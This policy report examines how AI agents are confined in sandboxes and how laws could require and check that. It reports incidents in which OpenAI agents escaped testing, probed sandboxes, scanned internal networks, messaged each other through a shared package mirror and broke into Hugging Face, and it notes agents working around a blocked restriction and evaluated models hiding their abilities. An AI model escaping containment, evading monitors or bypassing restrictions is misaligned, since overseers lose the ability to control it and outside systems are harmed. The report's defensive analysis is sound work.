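A law that applies only once a product reaches customers could miss internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside its own company before or without release. One example is the research model behind most of the trouble at Hugging Face. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors".

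The AI Act is product legislation, as the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", who develops a model and places it on the market by making it available in the EU for the first time. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. This exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters had deliberate trials in mind, and an agent's escape from a closed test does not clearly count as one. A recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, also exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

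The Commission's position that duties apply from pre-training to a model's retirement has some support in the Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. The position also makes practical sense for a model intended for release, because a risk assessment begun on launch day would come too late to help contain the model during training. It is much harder to apply to a model that will never go on sale, because its developer may never become the model's "provider". Gori told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

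These powers belong to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Those remedies suit products on sale, but a research model has no customers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office can also obtain access to models and require mitigation, but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin said a provider can respond to a restriction by shutting the model down and using another. He would prefer regulators to specify measures they could demand, possibly including limits on internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

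In its first formal requests for information, the Office asked more than 30 providers about protection against security threats, independent external testing and monitoring after release. The Commission separately pressed some providers over missing summaries of their training data.

The Commission's position may face a harder test over an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public package source for the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the AI Act required. If the report was due, the reporting duty applied to an accident in testing, as the Commission's lifecycle reading implies. OpenAI could reply that the duty did not apply to a model that was not yet on the market. A fine would probably bring that argument before the EU's courts. If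 the Commission took no action, other developers would have reason to treat the duty as optional during testing.

American legislators have dealt with internal use more directly. SB 53 applies once a developer has started training a frontier model. Large developers must explain how they manage risks from internal use and send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. Developers must publish a separate report when they release a model. The FRONTIER Act would require the same three-monthly summaries, extend the verifiers' assessments to internal use, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend even the development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

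Even when a law covers a system, the developer may not have to report a failure, because each law defines "incident" differently. California requires reports within 15 days, and New York and Illinois within 72 hours. But the Future of Privacy Forum explains that the state definitions mostly require actual harm, such as death or injury, with an exception for some cases of a model deceiving its developer. The agents at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report what happened to California.

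Under the FRONTIER Act, "loss of control" would count as an incident even if it caused no harm, though the bill does not define the phrase. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face break-in, the deadline would have fallen two days after OpenAI went public. A regulator might argue that it started on 5 July, when OpenAI opened its own security incident, which would have put the deadline eight days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

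The Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, would probably not have covered it, because the breach began in a structured test of an unreleased model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) lists the bill's triggers as loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

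The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026, except that the Illinois entry dates from June.

| Measure | Main thresholds | Internal deployment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or by designation | Covered from pre-training, says the Commission; lawyers disagree | In force; AI Office powers since August 2026 |
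| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million annual revenue | Covered by risk frameworks and regular summaries to the state | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million annual revenue | Covered by risk frameworks | Signed; applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations; revenue test for main duties | Covered by risk frameworks | Passed; awaiting signature in June 2026 |
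| US FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations; two tiers by revenue and spending | Covered by summaries, outside assessments and emergency orders | Bill, in House committee |

### The bills before Congress

The American entries could change quickly. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the sponsor's summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the Act would override. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, outlined a revision that would override only less protective state laws. The revision still had no bill text a week later, so the July thresholds remain the only ones available.

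Three other House members published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers over dangerous models, and would let states go further. The announcement gives no compute or revenue threshold. Don Beyer said the three were still taking advice on the text.

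The Senate is further behind. Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the negotiations had stalled. A separate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing for a vote in mid-September, when House Speaker Mike Johnson was warning against burdensome regulation.

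Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends in early January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new House, with Lieu in their leadership. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is already drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

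## How a sandbox confines an AI agent

A law that only requires a sandbox leaves most of the decisions to the developer, because engineers use the word for anything from a few restrictions on one program to a group of machines with its own guarded network. Kingscote (2026) argues in *Sandboxing and AI* that ready-made products may be enough for a coding agent on someone's own computer, but that tests of hacking ability need a whole set of controls. Nobody knows how to make an agent completely secure, as Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, so the best current practice in either case is to assume that the agent will misbehave and to limit the damage.

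The alternative to sandboxing is to have a person approve each action, but people tire of the prompts. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and has put more engineering effort into containment, which controls what an agent can do instead of supervising what it does.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Sandbox design draws on two old principles of computer security. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The software-engineering agent needs to read the invoicing code but not the payroll files. Complete mediation means checking every access, with no way around the check. A company that filters the agent's web traffic but doesn't check its access to a shared disk has broken this principle.

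Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software, because nobody knows in advance exactly what the agent will do. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give the example of installing a package and then running tests. The installation needs network access, but the tests should not keep it. A rule fixed for the whole job would have to leave the network open throughout, but their sandbox can withdraw access when the tests begin.

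### Installing one package

Suppose the agent finds that the invoicing program needs a driver, a small package for communicating with the new database. The model writes an installation command, and the scaffold passes it to the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this arrangement, in which the scaffold stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. Many packages run their author's code during installation with the agent's permissions, so the sandbox has to contain that code as well as the agent.

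The innermost layer restricts the installer's process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the installer's requests to use files, memory and devices. The installer runs as an ordinary user, can write to the project folder but not to system files, and can start only a limited number of other programs. These limits prevent a badly written or malicious package from altering the rest of the machine, but the package can still damage anything in the project folder. A serious flaw in the kernel could defeat this layer, because the kernel enforces the limits.

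A container adds a separate view of the machine, with its own files, network settings and list of running programs. An installer inside the container can't see a payroll program running outside it. But the container still uses the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let an installed package escape. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) treats containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines and uses them only for work that needs a graphics processor.

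A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A package that takes over that kernel controls only the simulation, and would still have to break through the software that runs it to reach the real machine. Prasakis (2026) chose this design for *SideKernel* for that reason, but adds that security also depends on how well engineers have built it. gVisor, an intermediate option, puts a substitute kernel between a container and the real kernel. Claude.ai uses gVisor, according to Willison (2026). None of these options protects data that the company shares with the sandbox. If the engineer connects the live customer database, the installer may be able to delete it without escaping the sandbox.

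Stronger isolation can start faster than weaker isolation. In Wang and Zheng's comparison, a program under process limits started in about 6 milliseconds, a small virtual machine in 100, gVisor in 200 and a Docker container in 300. *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40 percent. The models took half a second to three seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

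Physically separate hardware keeps the installer away from other customers' programs altogether. The security vendor Straiker says it runs tests requiring macOS on dedicated computers, one environment at a time, with a fresh virtual machine and new credentials for every attempt. Separate hardware protects against flaws that let one program affect another on the same machine, but it's expensive and doesn't restrict the network connection.

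Network rules limit which other computers the agent can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent could send out any sensitive file it can read if the sandbox lacked network limits, and could escape and gain network access if it lacked file limits. For the invoicing job, the company might block everything except its test servers and a package mirror, an internal service that supplies copies of approved packages. The installer could then fetch the driver but couldn't contact a stranger's server directly. The company should keep the rules outside the sandbox, where the installer can't edit them.

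A list of approved addresses is still a rough filter. Wang and Zheng point out that one address may offer both a service the agent needs and another that an attacker controls. Finer rules can distinguish between web requests, for example by allowing downloads but not uploads. To apply these rules to encrypted traffic, the company must let the filter decrypt the requests, so the filter becomes another system that needs protection.

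The installer needs only a credential for downloading packages from the mirror, not the agent's cloud keys. A service outside the sandbox could hold those keys and add them to approved requests. Willison quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never enter. But the agent could still ask the service to do something harmful with a key, so each key must also have narrow permissions. An expiry date limits how long a stolen key remains useful but doesn't prevent misuse before that date.

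Limits on time and spending catch failures that permissions miss, such as an installer that never finishes or an agent that keeps starting servers. The company could give the installation ten minutes and cap the whole job at five small servers. Time limits also help with containment. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident found that the longer the model worked on the hacking tests, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox. However, deleting a database takes seconds and costs almost nothing, so no reasonable limit on either time or spending would prevent it.

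The log should record the command, the exact version of the package and every connection the installer attempted. Equipment outside the sandbox should write it to storage that the agent can't change. Straiker, for example, keeps the credentials for its main evidence store off the machines that run the tests. A log can't show whether an approved package is malicious, and someone has to act on what it does show. In late June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the internal network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

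Stopping the run requires a channel that the agent and its scaffold cannot block. Singh and colleagues argue that a robot's stop command is not an independent safeguard if it waits in the same blocked queue as everything else. For the invoicing job, an engineer should be able to switch off the virtual machine from outside. That won't stop the cloud servers the agent has already started, so the engineer must also cancel the agent's keys and shut those servers down.

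Response speed also matters. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after the activity is detected, and agents can do a lot in that time. OpenAI is also building automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds.

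### Shared services as part of the boundary

The package mirror is the weak point in this design. Sandboxes must be able to reach it, and it may need internet access to fetch new packages. It therefore connects the two networks the company wanted to keep apart. If an agent takes control of the mirror, it can use the mirror's access without breaking out of its own virtual machine. If hundreds of sandboxes use the same mirror, their agents may also be able to exchange information through it.

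Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's containers did not contact public package sources directly, but many of them shared credentials for an internal mirror that could reach the internet. Agents used the mirror both to exchange messages and to get online. The mirror was a sensible precaution because it reduced direct contact with the internet, but it had become part of the sandbox's boundary and needed the same protection as the rest of it.

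The company in the example could make its mirror read-only for agents and give each job its own credentials. It could also use one machine to fetch and screen packages and another, without internet access, to deliver them to the sandboxes. Straiker goes further and loads approved software before a test starts. This removes the need for a live public source, but an agent that needs an unexpected driver during the test has to stop and ask for it.

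OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk model code and puts two separate layers of network controls around them. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services those machines share. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic also revised its containment designs after failures at trust boundaries and along permitted network paths.

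Services can also reveal more than the agent needs. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent whose only external network access, at first, was to language models through internal services. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Much of that history came from one request that returned more than a thousand model names. Under least privilege, the service would have returned only the names the agent needed.

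Adding layers helps less when they depend on the same service. For illustration, suppose each of two layers fails in 1% of serious attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of attacks. If half of each layer's failures come from losing the same administrator password, both fail in about 0.5%, 50 times as often. An assessor would therefore learn more by checking what the layers share than by counting them.

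### The eight components

The eight-part description from Singh and colleagues gives an assessor somewhere to record such dependencies. A fuller version for the invoicing job might look like this:

| Component | Entry for the invoicing job |
|---|---|
| System under test ($U$) | A named model version, with its scaffold, instructions and tools |
| Environment ($E$) | A copy of the invoicing code, an empty new database and 10,000 invented invoices |
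| Boundary ($B$) | The virtual machine, file permissions, network rules and cloud keys, plus the package mirror |
| Inputs ($C$) | A tampered package, a mirror that stops responding and a document containing hostile instructions |
| Monitoring ($M$) | Records of commands, connections and cloud activity, with alerts to security staff |
| Intervention ($I$) | Switching off the virtual machine, cancelling keys and shutting down test servers |
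| Evidence ($A$) | The configuration, package versions, complete logs and results of every test, including failures |
| Residual risk ($R$) | Unknown flaws in the virtual machine or mirror, and harmful code in the finished program |

The last entry is easy to overlook because it involves no escape. The company wants the agent's code to leave the sandbox, since the job is to produce a working invoicing program. If the driver contains a hidden flaw, an engineer will copy the flaw out with it on Thursday and install both on the live system. Someone therefore has to review the finished code, however good the sandbox is.

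The description also limits what the company can claim. Singh and colleagues discuss agents that complete tasks with sandboxed tools, and grade the evidence that such agents would be safe with real accounts as "absent", because those tests never show whether permission controls would contain them there. A successful trial with invented invoices likewise shows that the agent can do the work under those conditions, but not what would happen if the company gave it the real customer database.

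### What confinement costs

An agent is useful because of what it can access. Rescorla notes that developers can make an agent more capable just by adding tools, but it is very hard to reason about the safety of a tool that can run any command. Confinement removes some of the agent's access, which also makes the agent less useful.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full access and then under stricter policies. The strictest policy made agents run as ordinary users, kept system files read-only and allowed connections only to a fixed list of 205 internet domains and the agent's own vendor. Every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%.

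Dividing total cost by the number of tasks completed combines the two effects. For Grok 4.5, whose success rate fell the least, the cost per completed task rose from about 63 cents to $1.85. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell 18 points, but its cost per completed task rose only from 21 to 32 cents. A company choosing a model for a confined job should therefore test it under the restrictions that job will impose.

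Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because the policy prohibited something they required. Excluding those, the drop in success rate ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. This drop was concentrated in 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked. On the other 50, the average success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. A company could probably predict much of the drop by checking whether its usual way of doing a job still works inside the sandbox.

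The experiment may overstate the loss for a well-run company, because the agents received no warning about the restrictions and discovered them through error messages. An engineer could tell the software-engineering agent at the start that it must use the mirror. Davidovich and colleagues also did not test whether their policies would stop an attack, so the figures measure the loss from confinement but not how much security it adds.

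Restrictions can also lead agents to look for ways around them. Davidovich and colleagues found that agents almost never gave up early when a policy blocked them. On two tasks that they ran repeatedly, the median cost roughly tripled, mostly because agents built their own replacements for tools they couldn't install. Such persistence can be legitimate and even admirable. But at OpenAI in May, a sandbox accidentally blocked documents that a training task required, which made the task impossible, and the agent tried to get past the restriction. A confined agent needs an approved way to report that it is stuck and a person who will respond.

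Running sandboxes also costs money. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TideSand* that processors and memory made up 16% of the cost of running an agent on GPT-6 Sol, 34% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 74% on GPT-6 Luna. As models get cheaper, the sandbox accounts for more of the bill. Much of the reserved capacity sits idle while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so companies save money by sharing machines among sandboxes. Li and colleagues' system completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as one that reserved fixed resources for each sandbox. A rule requiring a separate machine for every agent would prevent these savings.

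Careless sharing can also distort results. If several sandboxes become busy at once, the software-engineering agent might blame its new database code for a slowdown caused by the overloaded machine. The same problem could affect safety tests, because an agent that runs out of time on a crowded machine may look less capable than it is.

### Training, evaluation, internal use and customer use

The balance between access and confinement changes over a model's life. During training, developers run many tasks that need different kinds of access. OpenAI gave some of its training environments no internet access and others limited browsing or package installation. A breach during training can change the model itself, as when OpenAI's training rewarded cheating, so the developer has to detect the breach before rewarding the result.

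Evaluations of dangerous abilities often run without a model's other safeguards, so the sandbox has to provide more of the protection. AISI's toolkit offers containers for simpler tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones. But a sandbox can make a test less realistic. AISI warns that an agent may notice the test even if testers remove identifying details, because an unusually empty environment is a clue. An agent that notices might behave better than usual or hide what it can do.

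An agent used inside the company that develops it is probably the hardest to confine. It needs real code and real computing clusters to help the company's engineers, and a copy of these systems with invented data may be of little use. The company may also ask it to work on the sandbox software, in which case someone other than the agent should have to approve the changes. Because the agent has this access, monitoring has to make up for some of the missing isolation.

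A developer can enforce a sandbox's limits on an agent that runs in the developer's own cloud, but a customer who runs an agent locally can usually turn the restrictions off. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents like OpenAI's Codex that work in a separate cloud sandbox for each task, with their own copy of the files and limited network access. Claude Code instead offers permission settings that range from asking about every action to running without approval.

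Many customers may have no sandbox. In Prasakis's survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in one. He recruited respondents through his own contacts and university and start-up groups, and treats the result as an informal signal. He also studied what put people off sandboxes, and found complaints about setting them up and sharing files with them. A legal duty on developers alone would do little for these users unless the sandbox came with the agent, already switched on, and was easy enough to use that they left it on.

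## Writing a sandboxing requirement and checking compliance

A legislator can write a sandboxing duty in three ways: by naming the technology a company must use, by setting a result it must achieve, or by requiring it to justify its own design. As of December 2026, no law in force in the EU or the United States expressly requires a developer to run an AI agent in a sandbox, so the choice is still open. That choice determines what an inspector can check before anything goes wrong.

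### Three ways to write the duty

For the software-engineering agent, a rule that names the technology might read:

> A company that lets an AI agent run commands must run the agent in a virtual machine and block every network connection except those to addresses on a written list.

An inspector could check this in an afternoon, and a firm with no security staff would know what to buy. But a company could comply and still list a package mirror that has internet access, or give the agent cloud keys that work from inside the virtual machine. Named controls also go out of date, or turn out never to have worked. Techzine describes a restriction that OpenAI used to let agents read websites without posting on them. It failed on an old site, DseWiki, which worked in a way OpenAI hadn't anticipated. A statute naming this restriction would have kept requiring it until legislators amended the text.

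A rule that sets a result could be shorter:

> An AI agent must not read, change or contact any system that its operator has not approved.

A rule that an agent may reach only the systems its operator has approved should remain useful as the technology changes, and it would have covered the cases in which someone left a connection open. But nobody can observe compliance in advance, so the regulator may first hear of a violation from the victim. A company could also approve "all services at our cloud provider", which would include many servers belonging to strangers. The drafter could close that gap by requiring the operator to name each system before the run starts. Requiring a result that testers can measure beforehand, such as withstanding a week of attacks by an equally capable agent, would allow earlier checks, but companies would then build sandboxes to pass that particular test.

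The remaining option puts the burden of proof on the company:

> Before the agent starts work, its operator must give the regulator a written argument, with evidence, that the agent cannot reach unapproved systems. The operator must stop the agent if any assumption in the argument proves false.

Safety engineers call such an argument a safety case. It suits unusual systems and requires the party that knows the design best to explain it. A company could evade the requirement by writing 200 pages about easy threats and leaving out the mirror, and only a regulator with skilled staff would notice. The safety case also stops being valid whenever the model, its tools or a shared service changes, so the clause needs to list the changes that require the company to revisit it.

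The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, takes a weak version of this approach. Large developers would have to write, publish and follow their own risk framework. The bill lists nine things the framework must cover, including risk thresholds, incident response and protecting the model's parameters from theft, but confinement isn't among them. An annual audit would check whether the developer had followed its framework, so a developer whose framework never mentioned sandboxes could pass with a poor sandbox. The licensed verifiers that very large developers must hire would also judge whether the framework is good enough. The bill directs the new Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, and these could include confinement.

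### The comparison with dangerous organisms

Biologists have worked under containment rules for decades. The EU's 2009 directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms combines elements of all three approaches. A laboratory assesses the organism and the planned work, then assigns the work to one of four classes, each with a minimum list of physical measures. Class 3 normally requires keeping the air pressure below that of the surrounding rooms and filtering the air that leaves. A laboratory unsure which class applies must take the stricter measures unless the authorities accept its evidence that milder ones are enough. Work in the two highest classes cannot start without official consent.

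A similar scheme for agents might put the invoicing job in class 2, provided its keys can only start small test servers, and hacking tests without the usual safeguards in class 4. The biological rules also apply to anyone who handles the organism, so a small laboratory that obtains a dangerous strain has the same duties as the one that engineered it, whereas most AI laws apply only to the developer.

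The comparison with biosafety has an important limit because an agent, unlike a microbe, can study its containment. A microbe's class also usually remains right for years, while an agent's class can change as soon as an engineer adds a key or installs a new model version. Biosafety rules draw on a long record of laboratory infections that showed which barriers fail. Classes for agents would rest on much thinner evidence, so they should probably expire automatically.

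### What laws and bills say now

The closest thing to a sandboxing rule is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the chapter lists four measures against insider threats: background checks, staff training, checks for tampering in training data, and sandboxes around models. The sandboxes are meant to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may depart from the listed security measures if it shows that its alternative protects equally well.

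CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest statement to that point of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Developers that don't sign the Code must still meet the AI Act's general duties to reduce systemic risks and provide adequate cybersecurity. The Act doesn't specify how to meet these duties, but the Commission could argue that an unconfined agent violates them.

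The Code's sandbox also has a narrow purpose, which is to keep a model's parameters from leaving. A sandbox that did only that would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were looking for information about a test. A separate commitment on safety measures comes closer to covering such a case, but it only gives examples to choose from, such as staged access, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and secure ecosystems for agents.

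According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the security commitment also does not cover a model less capable than one whose parameters the public can already download, and it ends for any model once the developer publishes the parameters. This exclusion makes sense for preventing theft, because nobody needs to steal a public file, but not for preventing an agent from attacking someone else's server, which a public model can do just as well as a secret one. As public models improve, the exclusion will cover more of the market.

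The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy whose tasks would include developing "recommended containment protocols". Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and parameters on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. They would face no fine for ignoring the protocols. However, the department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including standards and licensing, through which the protocols could become binding. Congress has not passed the bill.

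The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. An invoicing agent that edited the wrong folder would qualify. That breadth may be tolerable for a programme that gathers data, but a sandboxing duty with the same definition would put trivial slips and serious escapes in one category.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier legislation, and describes all three laws as built instead around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws require a developer to explain its safeguards, which puts some pressure on it to have good ones. The AI Kill Switch Act covers stopping a model after confinement has failed. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would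 let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

### OpenAI's rules since July 2026

OpenAI's own rules now go further than any of these texts. Besides requiring virtual machines and double network controls for high-risk code, the company bans internet access for such work, whether direct or through another service, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Agents doing this work can use only saved web content, while other research work may fetch live pages case by case. Neither the agents' workloads nor a compromised service should be able to alter its own network limits. OpenAI designs its systems assuming that attackers may already control a machine, or even a whole cluster, and tries to leave them almost no path outward.

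Inside OpenAI, a separate monitoring system must now read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and tests that involve tools. For the stronger Astra models, this applies to all use with tools. OpenAI is also adding tripwires (decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them), automated probes that test whether controls still work, and clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may restart it.

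This comes close to a draft statute, since it names the technology for the riskiest work and specifies a result for the network. But many of the measures were still under construction in August, and OpenAI can rewrite them at any time. They also require a lot of computing power. Techzine reports that OpenAI has set aside 20 percent of its training and evaluation computing power for monitoring.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that reading models' reasoning offers much practical protection, because spotting trouble in one transcript is far easier than raising useful alerts across millions. Simple arithmetic supports him, since a monitor that wrongly flags one run in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms in a million runs, and somebody has to judge each one. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for clearing severe alerts only works if such alerts are rare.

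### How an inspector could check

An inspector would normally start by reviewing the configuration, the network diagram, the list of approved systems and the change history. These documents take little effort to review and reveal bad designs, such as a mirror shared by hundreds of jobs, but they don't show whether the real network matches the diagram. Anthropic ran its tests believing there was no internet connection, and trying to open a web page from inside the test environment would have shown that there was one.

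Test attacks address this. For the invoicing job, the inspector could plant a tampered package in the mirror, put hostile instructions in a document, and leave a fake cloud key where the agent will find it. The inspector could then give a capable agent several days to try to get out by any route within agreed limits. The result holds only for that configuration on those days, so the certificate would no longer be accurate if an engineer opened a connection the following week to fix a fault.

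A regulator would want some checks to run all the time. A small program inside the sandbox could attempt a forbidden connection every hour and raise an alarm if it succeeds. This catches accidental changes very well but is much less likely to catch a new method of escape, because the program tries only what its developers thought of.

Users could see some of this information too. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and found that many show users that a sandbox exists, but few show its health, such as its age or signs of leakage. They want regulators to address this early, since developers have little commercial reason to do it themselves. It would help the engineer supervising the invoicing job to see that the last boundary test passed 40 minutes ago and that someone changed the mirror on Tuesday.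 A plain green light might be worse than nothing because, as Feng and colleagues warn, a poor measure can persuade users that a broken sandbox is healthy.

### Attestation and KNOX

Each of these checks relies partly on the company's honesty about what is running, and attestation reduces that reliance. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. When software starts there, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An inspector can remotely compare the signed hash with that of the approved version.

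*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a sandbox built around this idea, using Intel and NVIDIA hardware. The paper overstates the law by assuming that regulations require companies to run models in a regulatory sandbox, since participation is voluntary under the AI Act. The design would work equally well for inspecting technical confinement.

KNOX uses one model to plan and another to act. The planner reads the user's request before any outside material can influence it, and lists the exact tool calls it expects, in order. KNOX turns the list into a signed policy that also covers permitted requests to the operating system, relevant privacy law and conditions for stopping. As the second model works, a monitor compares each action it proposes with the next entry on the list and blocks any mismatch. The monitor records every action and verdict in a chain:

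$$c_i=H(c_{i-1}\,\|\,seq_i\,\|\,m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the fingerprint of record $i$, $seq_i$ is its number, $H$ is the hash function, and the bars mean joining the items. Because each value depends on the one before, deleting or editing an early record changes the final value, which the hardware has signed. Regulators in several countries can check the same record without seeing the model's parameters.

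Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with simulated versions of 40 services, such as email and shopping sites, and three small open-weight models as the agents. KNOX blocked every unplanned tool call and every forbidden operating-system request, and it obeyed every stop signal. Compliance with privacy law was harder to check, because another language model has to judge it. The judge caught all the unlawful disclosures by two of the agents but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it let through between 90% and 96% of the lawful ones. The extra checks took less than 1% of running time. That excludes the overhead of using protected hardware, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks.

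The monitor still needs an ordinary sandbox underneath because it cannot detect what happens inside a tool that is already running. In one experiment with 100 test cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of attempts to make forbidden requests, and restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest.

An exact comparison can't accept a mismatched action unless the code has a bug, so the perfect scores mainly show that the code works. They don't show whether a high-autonomy agent can work under such a check. The software-engineering agent can't list in advance every command it will need, and a monitor that blocked each unplanned step would halt the job almost immediately. Duddu and colleagues accept blocked work because a regulator can learn something about the agent from the share of blocked actions. A company that needs the work done would want a looser policy, perhaps one that permits any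 request to the package mirror. If the agent then misused the mirror to get online, the signed record would list each request as permitted.

KNOX also relies on the planner to write the policy, so a planner could grant more access than the task needs. The hardware signature does not directly prove that the operating-system restrictions for each task were installed, though Duddu and colleagues think an additional measurement would fix that. They do not cover physical attacks on the machine, which is a problem when the company under inspection owns it.

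### Combining the evidence

An inspector who has used all these methods will hold evidence of uneven quality. The weakest-link rule from Singh and colleagues is a cautious way to combine it:

$$\mathcal{L}(D)=\min_{d\in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

$D$ is the claim, and $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$ is the set of supports whose failure would each sink it. $e(d)$ is the grade of the evidence for support $d$, on a scale of absent, weak, moderate and strong. The claim earns the lowest grade in the set. Suppose the company claims that its agent cannot reach any unapproved system:

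| Support | What the inspector found | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| File and network limits | The running machine matches its documents, and test attacks failed | Strong |
| Logs | Complete, and stored where the agent can't change them | Strong |
| Cloud keys | Narrow permissions on paper, but incomplete tests | Moderate |
| Package mirror | Shared with other jobs, with only a partial review | Weak |

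The claim is weak, and attacking the virtual machine for another month won't strengthen it. The company has to either test the mirror or narrow its claim to "cannot reach unapproved systems except perhaps through the mirror". The narrower claim is honest but will not reassure many customers.

Singh and colleagues require the set to come from the threat analysis, so that a company can't improve its grade by leaving out the mirror, and they count unclear evidence as absent. They also note that the grade is not a probability, and that strong grades throughout don't prove a system safe, because the parts may interact. If two barriers can each contain the agent alone, the claim still holds when one fails, so the inspector should grade whatever both depend on, such as a shared password.

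### What a clean test record proves

Companies will naturally want to report how many attacks their sandbox survived. Suppose each trial has the same chance $p$ of an escape and the trials are independent. The chance of no escapes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

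If 300 trials produce no escapes, the upper bound on the escape rate is 1%. With a true rate of 0.5%, 300 trials would still produce no escapes about 22% of the time, and a company that then ran 10,000 jobs should expect around 50 escapes. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 trials without an escape. The 100 cases in the KNOX experiment would support only a claim of "below 3%", even if they were a fair sample of real attacks.

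The inspector also has to know about every batch of trials. If the true escape rate is 1%, a batch of 300 trials will show no escapes about one time in 20, so a company that kept running batches would have a better than even chance of getting at least one with no escapes by the fourteenth. A rule could require companies to register each batch before running it.

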